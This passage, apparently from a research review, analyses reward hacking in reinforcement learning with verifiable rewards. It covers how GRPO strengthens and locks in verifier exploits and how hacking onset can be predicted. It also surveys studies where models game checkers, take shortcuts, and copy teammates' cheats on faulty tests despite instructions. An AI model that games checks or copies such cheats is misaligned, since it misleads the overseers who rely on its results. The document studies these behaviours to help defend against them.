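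GRPO's comparison within groups explains much of this. If the judge accepts a share a of a group of eight rollouts, each accepted rollout has an advantage of

√(7(1 − a) / (8a)).

Early in training, vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. An exploit that was the only accepted answer in its group had an advantage of about 2.5.

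Rejected attempts also affect whether training strengthens an exploit. An exploit that fools the judge 60% of the time does much better than average on hard problems, where the judge accepts about 21% of all answers, so training strengthens it. On easy problems, where the judge accepts about 64%, the same exploit does slightly worse than honest attempts, so training weakens it. Lyu and colleagues found that a score based on how an exploit compares with other attempts was even better than exposure at distinguishing exploits that took hold from those that did not, ranking 99.3% of pairs correctly. However, the hard and easy problems came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

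By this reasoning, narrowing could raise or lower the risk. An exploit can add little reward on a problem the policy already solves reliably. But if narrowing has removed the only methods that worked on a problem, an exploit may be the only way left to earn a reward. Checkpoint studies found such losses on some problems, even as average accuracy rose.

### Takeover and lock-in

The first exploit doesn't always last. The six runs with two planted exploits show how similar starting points can end differently.

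| Run | First exploit: exposure and false-acceptance rate | Other exploit: exposure and false-acceptance rate | First takes hold | Other takes hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, first run | 3.33, 61% | 1.35, 90% | Step 60 | Never |
| Pair 1, second run | 3.37, 61% | 0.89, 90% | Step 50 | Step 70 |
| Pair 2, first run | 4.33, 69% | 1.46, 86% | Step 40 | Step 50 |
| Pair 2, second run | 4.55, 69% | 1.24, 86% | Step 40 | Step 170 |
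| Pair 3, first run | 3.23, 90% | 1.43, 30% | Step 60 | Never |
| Pair 3, second run | 3.66, 90% | 1.55, 30% | Step 50 | Never |

At the start, the judge rejects most answers to hard problems, so both exploits in each of the first two pairs do better than average. The more common one accumulates rewards faster. Once it makes up most of each group, the group's average acceptance rate approaches its own, and only a kind of answer that the judge accepts more often can still become more common.

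Suppose seven of eight rollouts use an exploit with a 61% false-acceptance rate and the eighth uses one with a 90% rate. The expected average is about 65%, so the eighth rollout is likely to do better than its group, and training strengthens the better exploit. An honest attempt that succeeds only a fifth of the time would do much worse than average, so training would weaken it. A better exploit can therefore replace the first one, but honest methods are hard to recover.

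A better exploit can replace the first one only if it still appears in the rollouts. In the first run of pair 1, the better exploit had vanished from the policy's outputs, so the first one stayed dominant. In the second run, the better exploit survived and replaced the first one 20 steps later, even though its starting exposure was lower. In pair 3, the judge already accepted the first exploit more often, so the other could not overtake it.

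This kind of lock-in is narrowing around an exploit. It stops the policy from finding better exploits or returning to honest work, and it hides the remaining flaws from developers. Lyu and colleagues simulated repairs by repeating runs with the judge set to reject a chosen exploit. In two cases they blocked the exploit that had taken hold first, and a different one took hold only 10 steps later than the original in one and 20 in the other. Fixing the flaw that a narrow policy exploits may therefore just expose the next one.

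### Why the starting rate doesn't settle the timing

When the other training settings stayed the same, the first exploit could be identified from exposure. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied when reward hacking comes to dominate under different settings. They recorded 325 GRPO runs, with more than 19 million rollouts, that trained two Qwen3 models (0.6 and 4 billion parameters) to solve programming problems. In most runs, a flaw let the model supply its own tests. In 20 runs, the reward accepted code that worked only on the examples in the question.

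The researchers define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. A policy that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach this point than one that hacked less. Runs with the same starting policy also diverged when they changed the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of rollouts per problem.

Chance also affects onset. When the researchers used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five more with identical settings, their predictions were off by 23.5% on average. A developer who sees one clean run therefore can't assume that a repeat will stay clean for as long.

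This is consistent with the results on exposure, because Lyu and colleagues compared exploits within a run, while Deng and colleagues compared whole runs. The starting rate also doesn't reflect how much reward honest attempts earn or how a hack rewarded on one problem affects behaviour on others. In the runs with visible examples, most answers that passed only those examples were at first ordinary mistakes. Answers written to fit the examples were much rarer, but they eventually dominated.

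Deng and colleagues found that hacking set in earlier with more rollouts per problem. An exploit used in 1% of rollouts appears at least once in 15% of groups of 16, but in 47% of groups of 64. Larger groups also counteract narrowing because they are less likely to miss a rare honest strategy, so the same change can reduce narrowing and speed up the discovery of exploits. The larger groups also raised the total number of rollouts per step, and the experiment didn't separate the two effects.

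The order of the problems had a large effect. The common choice of starting with easy problems and moving on to hard ones led to hacking earlier than many alternatives did. The researchers suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, and that correct answers to those problems are too rare to compete with an exploit. This explanation fits the results on hard prompts.

They also built a simulator, SimHack, to predict the onset of hacking before an expensive run. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At every step, it samples simulated rollouts from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities using effects learned from earlier runs, including effects of one problem on another. After learning from ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted the median onset for the larger one with an average error of 11.3%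 across eight settings. In one setting, both SimHack and the real runs have zero error, probably because hacking never became dominant in any run. Without that setting, SimHack's average error is 12.9%.

The researchers then used the simulator to choose four problem orders. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones, and accuracy before that point was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Developers can therefore delay hacking without making the policy less varied. But they need reference runs with hacks already labelled, so the method doesn't help with flaws that nobody has noticed.

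### When exploits displace correct answers

An exploit does less harm if it replaces failures than if it replaces correct solutions. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived a condition for telling these cases apart. Let a be the share of all answers that the checker accepts and h the share of accepted answers that are hacks. If the checker accepts every correct answer, the true success rate is a(1 − h). It falls when

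a × (rate of increase of h) > (1 − h) × (rate of increase of a).

For example, acceptance could rise from 50% to 80% while the hacked share of accepted outputs rises from 30% to 60%. The reward would improve by 30 percentage points, but the true success rate would fall from 35% to 32%.

Moya and colleagues also worked out what makes the hacked share grow. Let s_H, s_G and s_N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of hacks, correct answers and rejected answers. Under exact gradient ascent, the logarithm of the ratio of hacks to correct answers changes at the rate

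a(1 − a) [ (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + h ‖s_H − s_G‖² ].

The second term in the brackets is never negative and grows with the hacked share, so common hacks tend to reinforce themselves. The first term depends on what the answers have in common. It is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. If it is negative and large enough, training reduces the hacked share despite the flawed reward.

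The share of hacks among accepted answers at the start can therefore determine whether training improves accuracy. In a simplified simulation, accuracy and reward rose together when that share was 10%. At 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. Narrowing the model before this training would help if it removed hacks and hurt if it removed correct methods, because the balance between them matters more than the total variety.

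The researchers saw the worst case in a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. Its task was to replace a string of digits according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits. The prompt included a hint that was correct only in those two digits, and fine-tuning had already taught the model a mixture of correct answers, hacks and failures. After GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of its answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The exploit was deliberately easy, so these figures show how far displacement can go but not how common it is.

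Some exploits only exaggerate what the policy already does. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain why a set of rules allowed or blocked an action. One flawed reward checked that the listed reasons were sufficient but ignored irrelevant extras, so the policy learned to pad its lists. The flawed reward reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In all ten replications, the true score was lower than with an exact reward, though the size of the loss varied. Every model lists reasons, so narrowing offers little protection against an exploit that only requires listing more of them.

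Another reward in the same study checked only the final decision. Nearly every rollout passed, so the advantages were zero in 137 of 150 steps and the policy learned almost nothing. Uniform success can therefore stop useful learning as well as the spread of an exploit.

### What developers can learn from a varied policy

Even a varied policy might try hundreds of exploits without revealing any to its developers, unless they check some accepted answers in another way. Moya and colleagues proved that the record of a training run can't show whether hacks exist if the checker's verdicts are the only information about correctness. The record would be the same whether every accepted answer was right or some were wrong.

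Even partial checks can change the outcome. In the digit task, the researchers used independent labels to steer each update away from known hacks. Final accuracy was 97.2% when they checked every accepted answer and 95.2% when they checked a random quarter.

Developers can also test the reward before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the checker, which means feeding it large numbers of unusual or malformed answers to see what it wrongly accepts. This finds flaws without relying on the policy to discover them. Developers can then use exposure to help decide which flaws to fix first.

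Propensities are harder to measure for rare exploits. Lyu and colleagues took 4,000 samples, which was enough for their short runs. But an exploit absent from all 4,000 could still have a probability of up to about 0.075%, so it could appear as many as 75,000 times over 100 million rollouts.

### Do reasoning-trained models exploit more?

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found that models with heavy reinforcement learning exploited flaws more than others, though we might expect them to do so less if narrowing gave strong protection. He gave 13 models tasks that required several steps with software tools, such as cleaning data and analysing logs. Each task had an honest solution but also offered shortcuts, such as skipping a required check or reading the answer from a stray file. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that relied mainly on SFT after pretraining, took a shortcut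 in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the same base model, did so in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%).

This is strong evidence that the two training procedures produced different behaviour, but weak evidence about narrowing, because the procedures differed in many ways and Thaman didn't measure how varied the models' solutions were. R1-Zero's solutions may even be more varied, since in the Olmo 3 family SFT removed far more diversity than reinforcement learning from the base model did.

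Reinforcement learning also doesn't always produce a high exploit rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were trained with reinforcement learning as part of a broader process, took no shortcuts on the standard tasks. On harder versions, their rates were 1.8% and 1.2%, while R1-Zero's rose to 22.3%. No model's rate fell on the harder tasks, which fits the pattern seen during training. Closing off the shortcuts reduced the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without a clear loss of performance, so a better environment prevented most exploits by both narrow and varied models.

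*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about the cause. The researchers asked models to find a logical rule that separates two groups of toy trains, such as that the eastbound trains carry a red car. A weak checker tested only whether the answer sorted the given trains correctly, so a model could pass by listing the trains in each group instead of finding a rule. The researchers detected this by renaming the trains, which breaks a list but not a real rule.

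| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low / medium / high reasoning effort | 0 / 32 / 83 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 368 |
| Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) | 0 |
| Olmo 3.1 (32 billion parameters) | 13 |
| Eight models thought to lack RLVR | 0 |

Helff and colleagues conclude that these shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. But they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two Olmo models took no shortcuts despite RLVR training, so RLVR seems to make shortcuts possible but not inevitable. Olmo 3.1 had more RLVR than Olmo 3, which suggests that the length of training matters.

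The training experiment isolated the effect of the checker by comparing two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, one trained with the weak checker and one with a checker that renamed the trains. With the weak checker, the reward and the true score rose together until about step 250 and then diverged. After 500 steps, the gap between them was about 3.5 points on a ten-point scale. With the stronger checker, the gap stayed close to zero.

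The starting model was the Think checkpoint after SFT and DPO, which had kept only about a third of the base model's diversity in tests by Karouzos and colleagues. It still found the shortcut within a few hundred steps. Those tests used other tasks, so the model may have been more varied on the train problems. A more diverse model might have found the shortcut sooner, but no one has run that comparison.

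GPT-5 Mini took more shortcuts when it had more room to reason, which suggests another way that narrowness can fail to prevent exploits. A model can try many ideas in a long reasoning trace before settling on an answer, so similar final answers don't prove that it explored little.

Agents can also explore over several tasks. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) let models play ten word games in a row, with the answer in a hidden file, while remembering the earlier games. Three of the five models used the file in this test, often only after several games, and once a model had used it, it almost always did so again. No training took place between games, so memory alone was enough for the models to keep using the file.

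### Does training for diversity raise the exploit rate?

If varied policies find more exploits, rewarding variety could make the problem worse. Models can also exploit the variety bonus itself, a risk that Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to control in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*. Their method, DIVER, compares each rollout with the others for the same problem and gives a bonus for different wording or formulas. They limited the size of the bonus, reduced it during training and gave it only for correct answers.

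The last precaution was essential. When the researchers paid the bonus for all answers, or only for wrong ones, the policy learned to earn it by writing longer and longer responses, and accuracy on test problems fell. A length penalty stopped the growth but didn't restore accuracy. Hu and colleagues also present a proof that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. Yet the bonus for a complete answer is proportional to its diversity score, so it favours unusual answers over common ones that are equally correct.

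These precautions protect the bonus but not the original reward. An exploit that fools the checker counts as correct, so it can earn the bonus too. Suppose the checker accepts five of eight rollouts. Four use the same honest method and earn 1 each, and the fifth uses an unusual exploit and earns 1.2 with the bonus. Under GRPO, the exploit has an advantage of about 1.08, and each honest answer has an advantage of about 0.69. Without the bonus, all five would have an advantage of about 0.77.

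Other methods also depend on the checker being accurate. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) gives more weight to uncommon accepted solutions and keeps entropy higher than ordinary GRPO does. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) proposes a measure of entropy that counts only accepted answers, so that a policy gains nothing from varied mistakes. Both approaches are sensible when the checker is right, but when it is wrong they can preserve a rare exploit that ordinary training might have lost.

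No known study directly compares exploit rates with and without diversity training. The closest is *DPEPO* (2026), which gives agents a bonus for exploring in varied ways and includes an analysis of reward hacking. It reports that the amount of exploration stayed stable during training, which is evidence about whether agents overused the bonus, but it gives no exploit rate.

The indirect evidence is mixed. In the core runs by Lyu and colleagues, none of the 112 combinations of run and exploit led to exploitation at the lowest dose, compared with two at the middle dose and seven at the highest. This suggests that making exploits more common raises the risk, although the trend narrowly missed statistical significance. But diversity training also makes rare honest methods more common. If those methods solve more of the hard problems, accepted exploits have a smaller advantage and may not spread.

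Developers might get some of the benefits of wide exploration with less risk by using a separate model to explore. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) trains one model to explore widely, filters its solutions for correctness and quality, and trains a second model on those that remain. Developers could add an independent check for exploits to the filter and use the rejected solutions to find flaws in the reward. The second model would still be trained on any exploit that earns a high reward and passes the filter.

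## Comparisons of released models: do many deployments fail alike?

Every deployment of a released model runs the same weights, so an exploit that training has reinforced is present in all of them. Models from different developers have different weights, but similar training could still give them similar weaknesses. Narrowing limits what a model does, so it directly affects every copy of that model. It makes different models more alike only if they narrow towards the same behaviour. In the experiments by d'Aliberti and colleagues, different models settled on different answers.

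### What correlation changes

Suppose that a company runs 1,000 deployments and each one fails on 1% of days. The company should expect 10 failures a day, however the failures are related. Their variance is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where n is the number of deployments, p is the chance that one fails, and ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two.

| Pairwise correlation | Mean failures per day | Standard deviation |
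|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 1 (all or none) | 10 | 99.5 |

Even with a correlation of 0.1, when one deployment fails, the chance that any given other deployment fails on the same day rises from 1% to about 11%.

The correlation alone does not determine how bad the worst day is. A correlation of 0.1 could arise if a shared condition occurs on 9% of days and causes about 109 failures each time, with none on other days. It could also arise if about nine deployments fail independently on a normal day, but all 1,000 fail together on one day in 1,000. In the second case, there is about a 70% chance that a year of records would contain no sign of the danger.

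Correlated errors also weaken a system in which models check one another. If three checkers each err in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. If the three always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and two of the checkers add nothing. The gap is larger when bad work has to get past all three, since independent checkers all miss it in 0.1% of cases and checkers that always err together miss it in 10%.

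### Copies of one model

Copies of a model can still give different answers, because each one samples its own output. Suppose that all copies receive the same task, drawn at random, and that each fails on it with probability q. The correlation between two copies' failures is then

ρ = Var(q) / [q̄(1 − q̄)],

where q̄ is the average of q over all tasks. The correlation is zero if every task is equally likely to cause a failure, and 1 if each task causes a failure either always or never.

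In the earlier example of two models and two problems, model A failed on each problem 70% of the time, so its copies would fail independently. Model B failed on one problem 10% of the time and on the other every time. Model B was more accurate on average, but the correlation between its copies' failures would be 0.82. When training makes a model reliable on some tasks and consistently wrong on others, its copies fail together more often even as the total number of failures falls.

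Committing to one strategy has a similar effect. In the earlier example, a change disables one of two methods. If 1,000 copies chose between the methods at random, about 500 would fail, give or take 16. If they all used the same method, either all or none would fail.

Copies of a model in real use mostly receive different inputs, which makes their failures less correlated. A shared condition, such as a software update that changes how a common tool responds, can make them correlated again.

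In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study the related problem of how often k simple yes-or-no classifiers trained on a single dataset will all be wrong about the same case. Some errors depend on random choices made in training, so another training run may get the same case right. Under a stability condition, the chance that all k are wrong shrinks exponentially as k grows.

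Other errors come from gaps in the data, and adding classifiers does not fix them. If a group makes up one in 1,000 cases, a dataset of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing no member of that group. Every classifier trained on a dataset with this gap may fail for the group. Reducing the chance of the gap below 0.1% takes about 7,000 examples.

Copies of a language model have the same weights and training data, so their answers to the same prompt differ only because of sampling. Asking another copy helps with errors the model makes occasionally, but not with errors it makes every time.

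### Do different models give the same answers?

*Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that models resemble one another. It compared models' responses to 100 open-ended requests. A separate model turned each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers measured how similar the lists were. Pairs of different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses paired at random. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise phone cases, and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

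In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer and colleagues challenge this evidence, mainly because its baseline is random pairs of responses. These pairs mostly answer different requests, so they share no subject or format, and any two sensible answers to the same request would be more similar. In the original researchers' data, responses that answered the same request with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The lowest averages between models are therefore about what we would expect from responses that share only the request.

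Some of the effect remains under the stricter baseline. The original pairs exceeded the study's similarity threshold of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did.

The finding that the 50 most similar responses come from about eight models also needs a baseline. The number would be one if each model gave its own distinct kind of answer, and about 22 if the answers didn't depend on the model. Nobody has measured what it would be for 25 varied writers.

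Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the original study's main example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had reported that responses from 25 models formed two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. But in the data they shared with Schaeffer and colleagues, which covered 43 models, 90.2% of responses mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving. The two-group description was wrong, but the responses were even more concentrated on one idea than it implied.

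This example exaggerates the general pattern, because metaphors for time were among the least varied across the 12 topics that the critics tested. The river is also an ancient human metaphor for time, so the models may only be reproducing what people write. A comparison with human responses would help settle this. Schaeffer and colleagues began collecting such responses but did not use them, because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

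### A comparison with people

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) compares models with people without using similarity scores. Parikh asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", using each prompt eight times per model. Two answers count as the same only if they are the same word, ignoring plurals and spelling variants.

The models often gave the same answers. "Oak" made up 95% of answers for trees and "hammer" 95% for tools, and in 28 of the 96 categories a single word accounted for at least 80% of answers. When the prompt allowed any word in English, 46% of answers were "serendipity". Models that did not give the most common answer often agreed on the alternative too. For example, when asked for a condiment, 91% of the answers other than ketchup were mustard.

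Parikh had human data for 20 categories from an older study in which people listed examples of each. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average but only 36% of people's first answers, and the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories. Models repeat themselves, which could inflate the 69% figure, so Parikh also gave each model a single vote in the 14 categories with complete human data. The top answer then received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of people's.

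This is better evidence that models are more alike than people, but the comparison is flawed because the people were American students around 2004 who listed as many examples as they could instead of choosing one. For a safety argument, we also need evidence that models make the same mistakes, and this comparison provides little because "oak" is a good answer.

### Shared mistakes and the choice of baseline

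*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. Its baseline treats all wrong options as equally likely, so the models would agree on a third of these questions if there were four options, and on a ninth if there were ten.

But some wrong options are more tempting than others, and some questions are harder for all models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much this matters, using the same two collections of results as Kim and colleagues. One covers 72 models on 14,042 questions, and the other covers 451 models on 11,994 harder questions.

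A simple baseline uses only the models' accuracies, p₁ and p₂, and expects two models to be both right or both wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Jo and colleagues added difficulty by estimating the chance that model j is right about item i as

Φ(a_i θ_j + d_i),

where θ_j is the model's ability, d_i is how easy the item is, a_i is how strongly ability affects the result, and Φ turns the total into a probability. Each item is one answer option, so the formula can also account for tempting wrong options. Any correlation that remains is the excess that difficulty and ability cannot explain. With this richer baseline, the excess shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models a strong positive correlation became slightly negative.

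Differences in difficulty alone can make checkers' errors correlate. Suppose that 10% of cases are hard, and that three checkers each get 55% of the hard cases and 5% of the easy ones wrong, independently of one another within each kind of case. Each checker is then wrong 10% of the time overall. Any two of them will be both right or both wrong 86.5% of the time, compared with 82% under the simple baseline, and their errors will have a correlation of 0.25. Once the baseline accounts for difficulty, the excess correlation is zero.

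The richer baseline can also hide real similarities between models, because researchers have to infer how hard each question is from the models' own results. If every model in a comparison has the same blind spot, the questions in it will just look hard. Jo and colleagues found almost no excess correlation when they analysed OpenAI's models alone, but it appeared among those same models as they added models from other developers.

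They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, so researchers have to decide beforehand which causes of agreement they consider ordinary. The larger collection offers some firmer evidence. Its models fell into two groups that matched their developers and model families better than their strengths in particular subjects, and Jo and colleagues conclude that there is some real similarity among them.

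The choice of baseline doesn't change how often someone who relies on several models will see them fail together, but it matters for choosing a remedy. The three checkers in the example have no excess correlation once the baseline accounts for difficulty, yet their majority is still wrong in 6.4% of cases, more than twice the 2.8% that independent errors would give. A model from another developer may help if the cause is shared training. If some cases are hard for every model, a different kind of check, such as running the code or asking a human expert, is more likely to work.

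### When people use the same models

The work people do with similar models is not necessarily as similar as the models themselves. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 programs submitted to 285 machine-learning contests on Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. Contestants in each contest worked on the same problem, which makes their programs easier to compare.

Machine-learning programs often set a random seed, a number that makes their results repeatable. Its value rarely matters. The number 42 was already popular as a joke from a comic novel, and by May 2026, 91.9% of the programs that set a seed used it at least once. According to the regression results, this share rose by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT's release and about 1.2 points a month afterwards.

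Burtch then measured how similar the programs in each contest were, both in their literal text and in what the code does. After ChatGPT's release, the programs gradually became more alike in their text, mainly in features such as variable names and data-loading routines. They did not become more alike in the machine-learning algorithms they used, and neither measure of variety in approach declined significantly.

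This result does not rule out that approaches converged as quickly as text. The estimated monthly change in the distance between approaches was −0.0007, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0021 to 0.0006, which includes the change of −0.0017 that Burtch found for text. Contests with more AI-written comments also had slightly more similar approaches, although this association was about half as strong as the one for text.

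Burtch's explanation is that people choose the approach themselves and leave the details to the model, so the details converge while the approaches stay varied. If that is right, the findings apply only weakly to autonomous agents, which choose the approach as well. Kaggle also rewards contestants for differing from their rivals, an incentive most deployments lack.

### Does reasoning training make models more alike?

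If reinforcement learning pushes every model towards the same solutions, models should become more alike during that stage of training. Parikh tested this with open models whose developers had published a checkpoint after each stage. Parikh scored each model by its surprisal, the average of −log₂ of the probability of its answers among the answers of the 105 models in the census. A lower score means more conventional answers, and a drop of one bit means the answers are typically twice as common among the other models.

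| Stage | Olmo 3.1, 32 billion parameters | Olmo 3, 7 billion | Tulu 3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.88 | 5.82 | 8.69 |
| After SFT | 2.44 | 3.74 | 5.62 |
| After DPO | 2.18 | 3.36 | 5.75 |
| After reinforcement learning | 2.15 | 3.26 | 5.92 |

SFT made by far the largest difference in all three. Reinforcement learning moved the Olmo models slightly closer to the others and Tulu 3 slightly further away. The large model never answered "serendipity" as a base model, but did so 14% of the time after SFT and 2% after reinforcement learning.

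The drop during SFT is partly misleading, because base models often fail to answer the question at all. Parikh therefore compared the probabilities each base model assigned to a handful of popular answers in every category. Of these answers, the most popular was already the most probable in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance, and SFT did not raise that share.

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) also trace the similarity to pretraining. They sampled responses to the requests from *Artificial Hivemind* at each training stage of four Olmo and Tulu models. Responses from the same model were already very similar after SFT, and later stages increased the similarity only modestly. They used the measure that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised, so the changes between stages are more informative than the absolute scores.

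Base models also converged when the researchers gave them an assistant-style prompt, but not all on the same metaphor. Given a prompt that began "Sure! Happy to help", the Llama 3.1 base model compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors. The Olmo 3 and Qwen3 base models compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs.

Fortier and colleagues then tried to teach the Llama model unusual metaphors during SFT. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had almost no effect, whereas a single example of a metaphor the model already favoured made that metaphor much more common. They conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it. This conclusion is too strong, because the model learned an implausible metaphor after five to seven repetitions, and developers' datasets contain far more examples than this experiment used.

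Reasoning at the time of use may matter more than reasoning training. For 25 models that can answer with or without written reasoning, Parikh found an average surprisal of 1.54 bits with the default reasoning settings and 2.10 bits with reasoning switched off. On average, reasoning made a model's answers about 1.5 times as common among other models, and it made them more common for 22 of the 25. Karouzos and colleagues found that switching off reasoning rarely made the Olmo 3 Think model's answers more varied. The two results can both be true because Karouzos and colleagues measured variety within one model, while Parikh compared answers across models.

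Training after the base model can also make models diverge. DeepSeek-V3.2 was built from the same base as an earlier release, V3-0324, with further training and a new reinforcement learning recipe. Its surprisal was 3.23 bits, compared with 1.61 for V3-0324, mostly because it chose from a wider range of answers.

None of these studies directly tests the similarity that RLVR would be most likely to cause, because they used metaphors and one-word answers rather than mathematics or programming. Models that RLVR makes more accurate will agree more often simply because they are right more often. By chance alone, two models that are each right half the time will be both right or both wrong on 50% of questions, and for two that are each right 90% of the time, the figure is 82%. To find out whether reasoning training makes the remaining mistakes more alike, researchers would need to compare the errors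 of several model families before and after RLVR.

### Similar answers, different rates of cheating

Models that choose the same tree can behave very differently when they have a chance to cheat. The security company Gray Swan tests AI agents in 25 scenarios and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026).

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
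| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Two Google models differ almost eightfold, so even a shared developer does not guarantee similar behaviour. The spread also limits how strongly some of these models can fail together. If two models cheat at rates p₁ and p₂, with p₁ the lower, the correlation between them cannot exceed

√[p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))].

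For GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, this limit is 0.07. An operator who replaced one model with the other would see a very different number of failures.

Models that cheat at different rates can still share weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra's few cheats could all occur in situations where Gemini 3.8 Flash also cheats. For Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the correlation could be as high as 0.78 given their cheating rates. Both would cheat in about 32% of matched runs if they cheated independently, and in 50.9% if their cheating overlapped as much as possible. Only results for each scenario could show which figure is closer to the truth.

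### When agents copy one another

Deployments can also fail alike because one learns bad behavior from another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

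Agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna, which Vaid used in most of the experiments, cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. When they could see a record in which a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The agents were not trained between these conditions, so the difference came from what they had read.

One accepted cheat was often enough, but the models varied in how readily they copied it.

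| Model | No accepted cheat in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Luna's rate of 44% without any example has a separate cause. The team instructions stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to single agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. A shared instruction can therefore make many deployments fail together even if they never communicate.

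Some agents copied cheats even after a reviewer had rejected them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the record still cheated. The example may work partly as permission, since agents copied more when the record marked the cheat as accepted. It may also work partly as a demonstration, since even a rejected cheat shows how to pass a test that correct code always fails.

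Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each one saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no label showed whether its work had been accepted. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating does not always carry over to new tasks.

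Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 agents with one warning from an honest agent, and to 2 with two warnings. But once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with a flawed test to train small open models that had read documents about how the testing software worked. The models learned to cheat, and code from two of them was given to other agents as reference material for new tasks. The researchers counted an answer as a hack only if it used a known trick, passed the flawed test and failed a stricter one.

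With ten pieces of code from the more infectious source, Claude Opus 4.7 produced hacks in 84.9% of its answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%. The rate was 17.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Most of the open models also had rates near zero, perhaps because some could not reproduce the trick. A low rate therefore doesn't always indicate good alignment.

The researchers also passed code along chains of agents, each seeing only the previous agent's work. On the full set of tasks, the proportion of hacks gradually fell as agents contributed honest solutions. On hard tasks, hacking sometimes persisted or even increased after its original source had left, and in one series of chains the excuses in the code became more persuasive along the chain.

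A short calculation with quantities that Hu and colleagues define shows why difficulty matters. Suppose that a small share x of the passing solutions are hacks, and each agent sees k of them. The chance that it sees exactly one hack is about kx. If it then copies the hack with probability θ, and agents that see no hack pass the test with probability u, the share of hacks at the next step is about

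(kθ/u) x.

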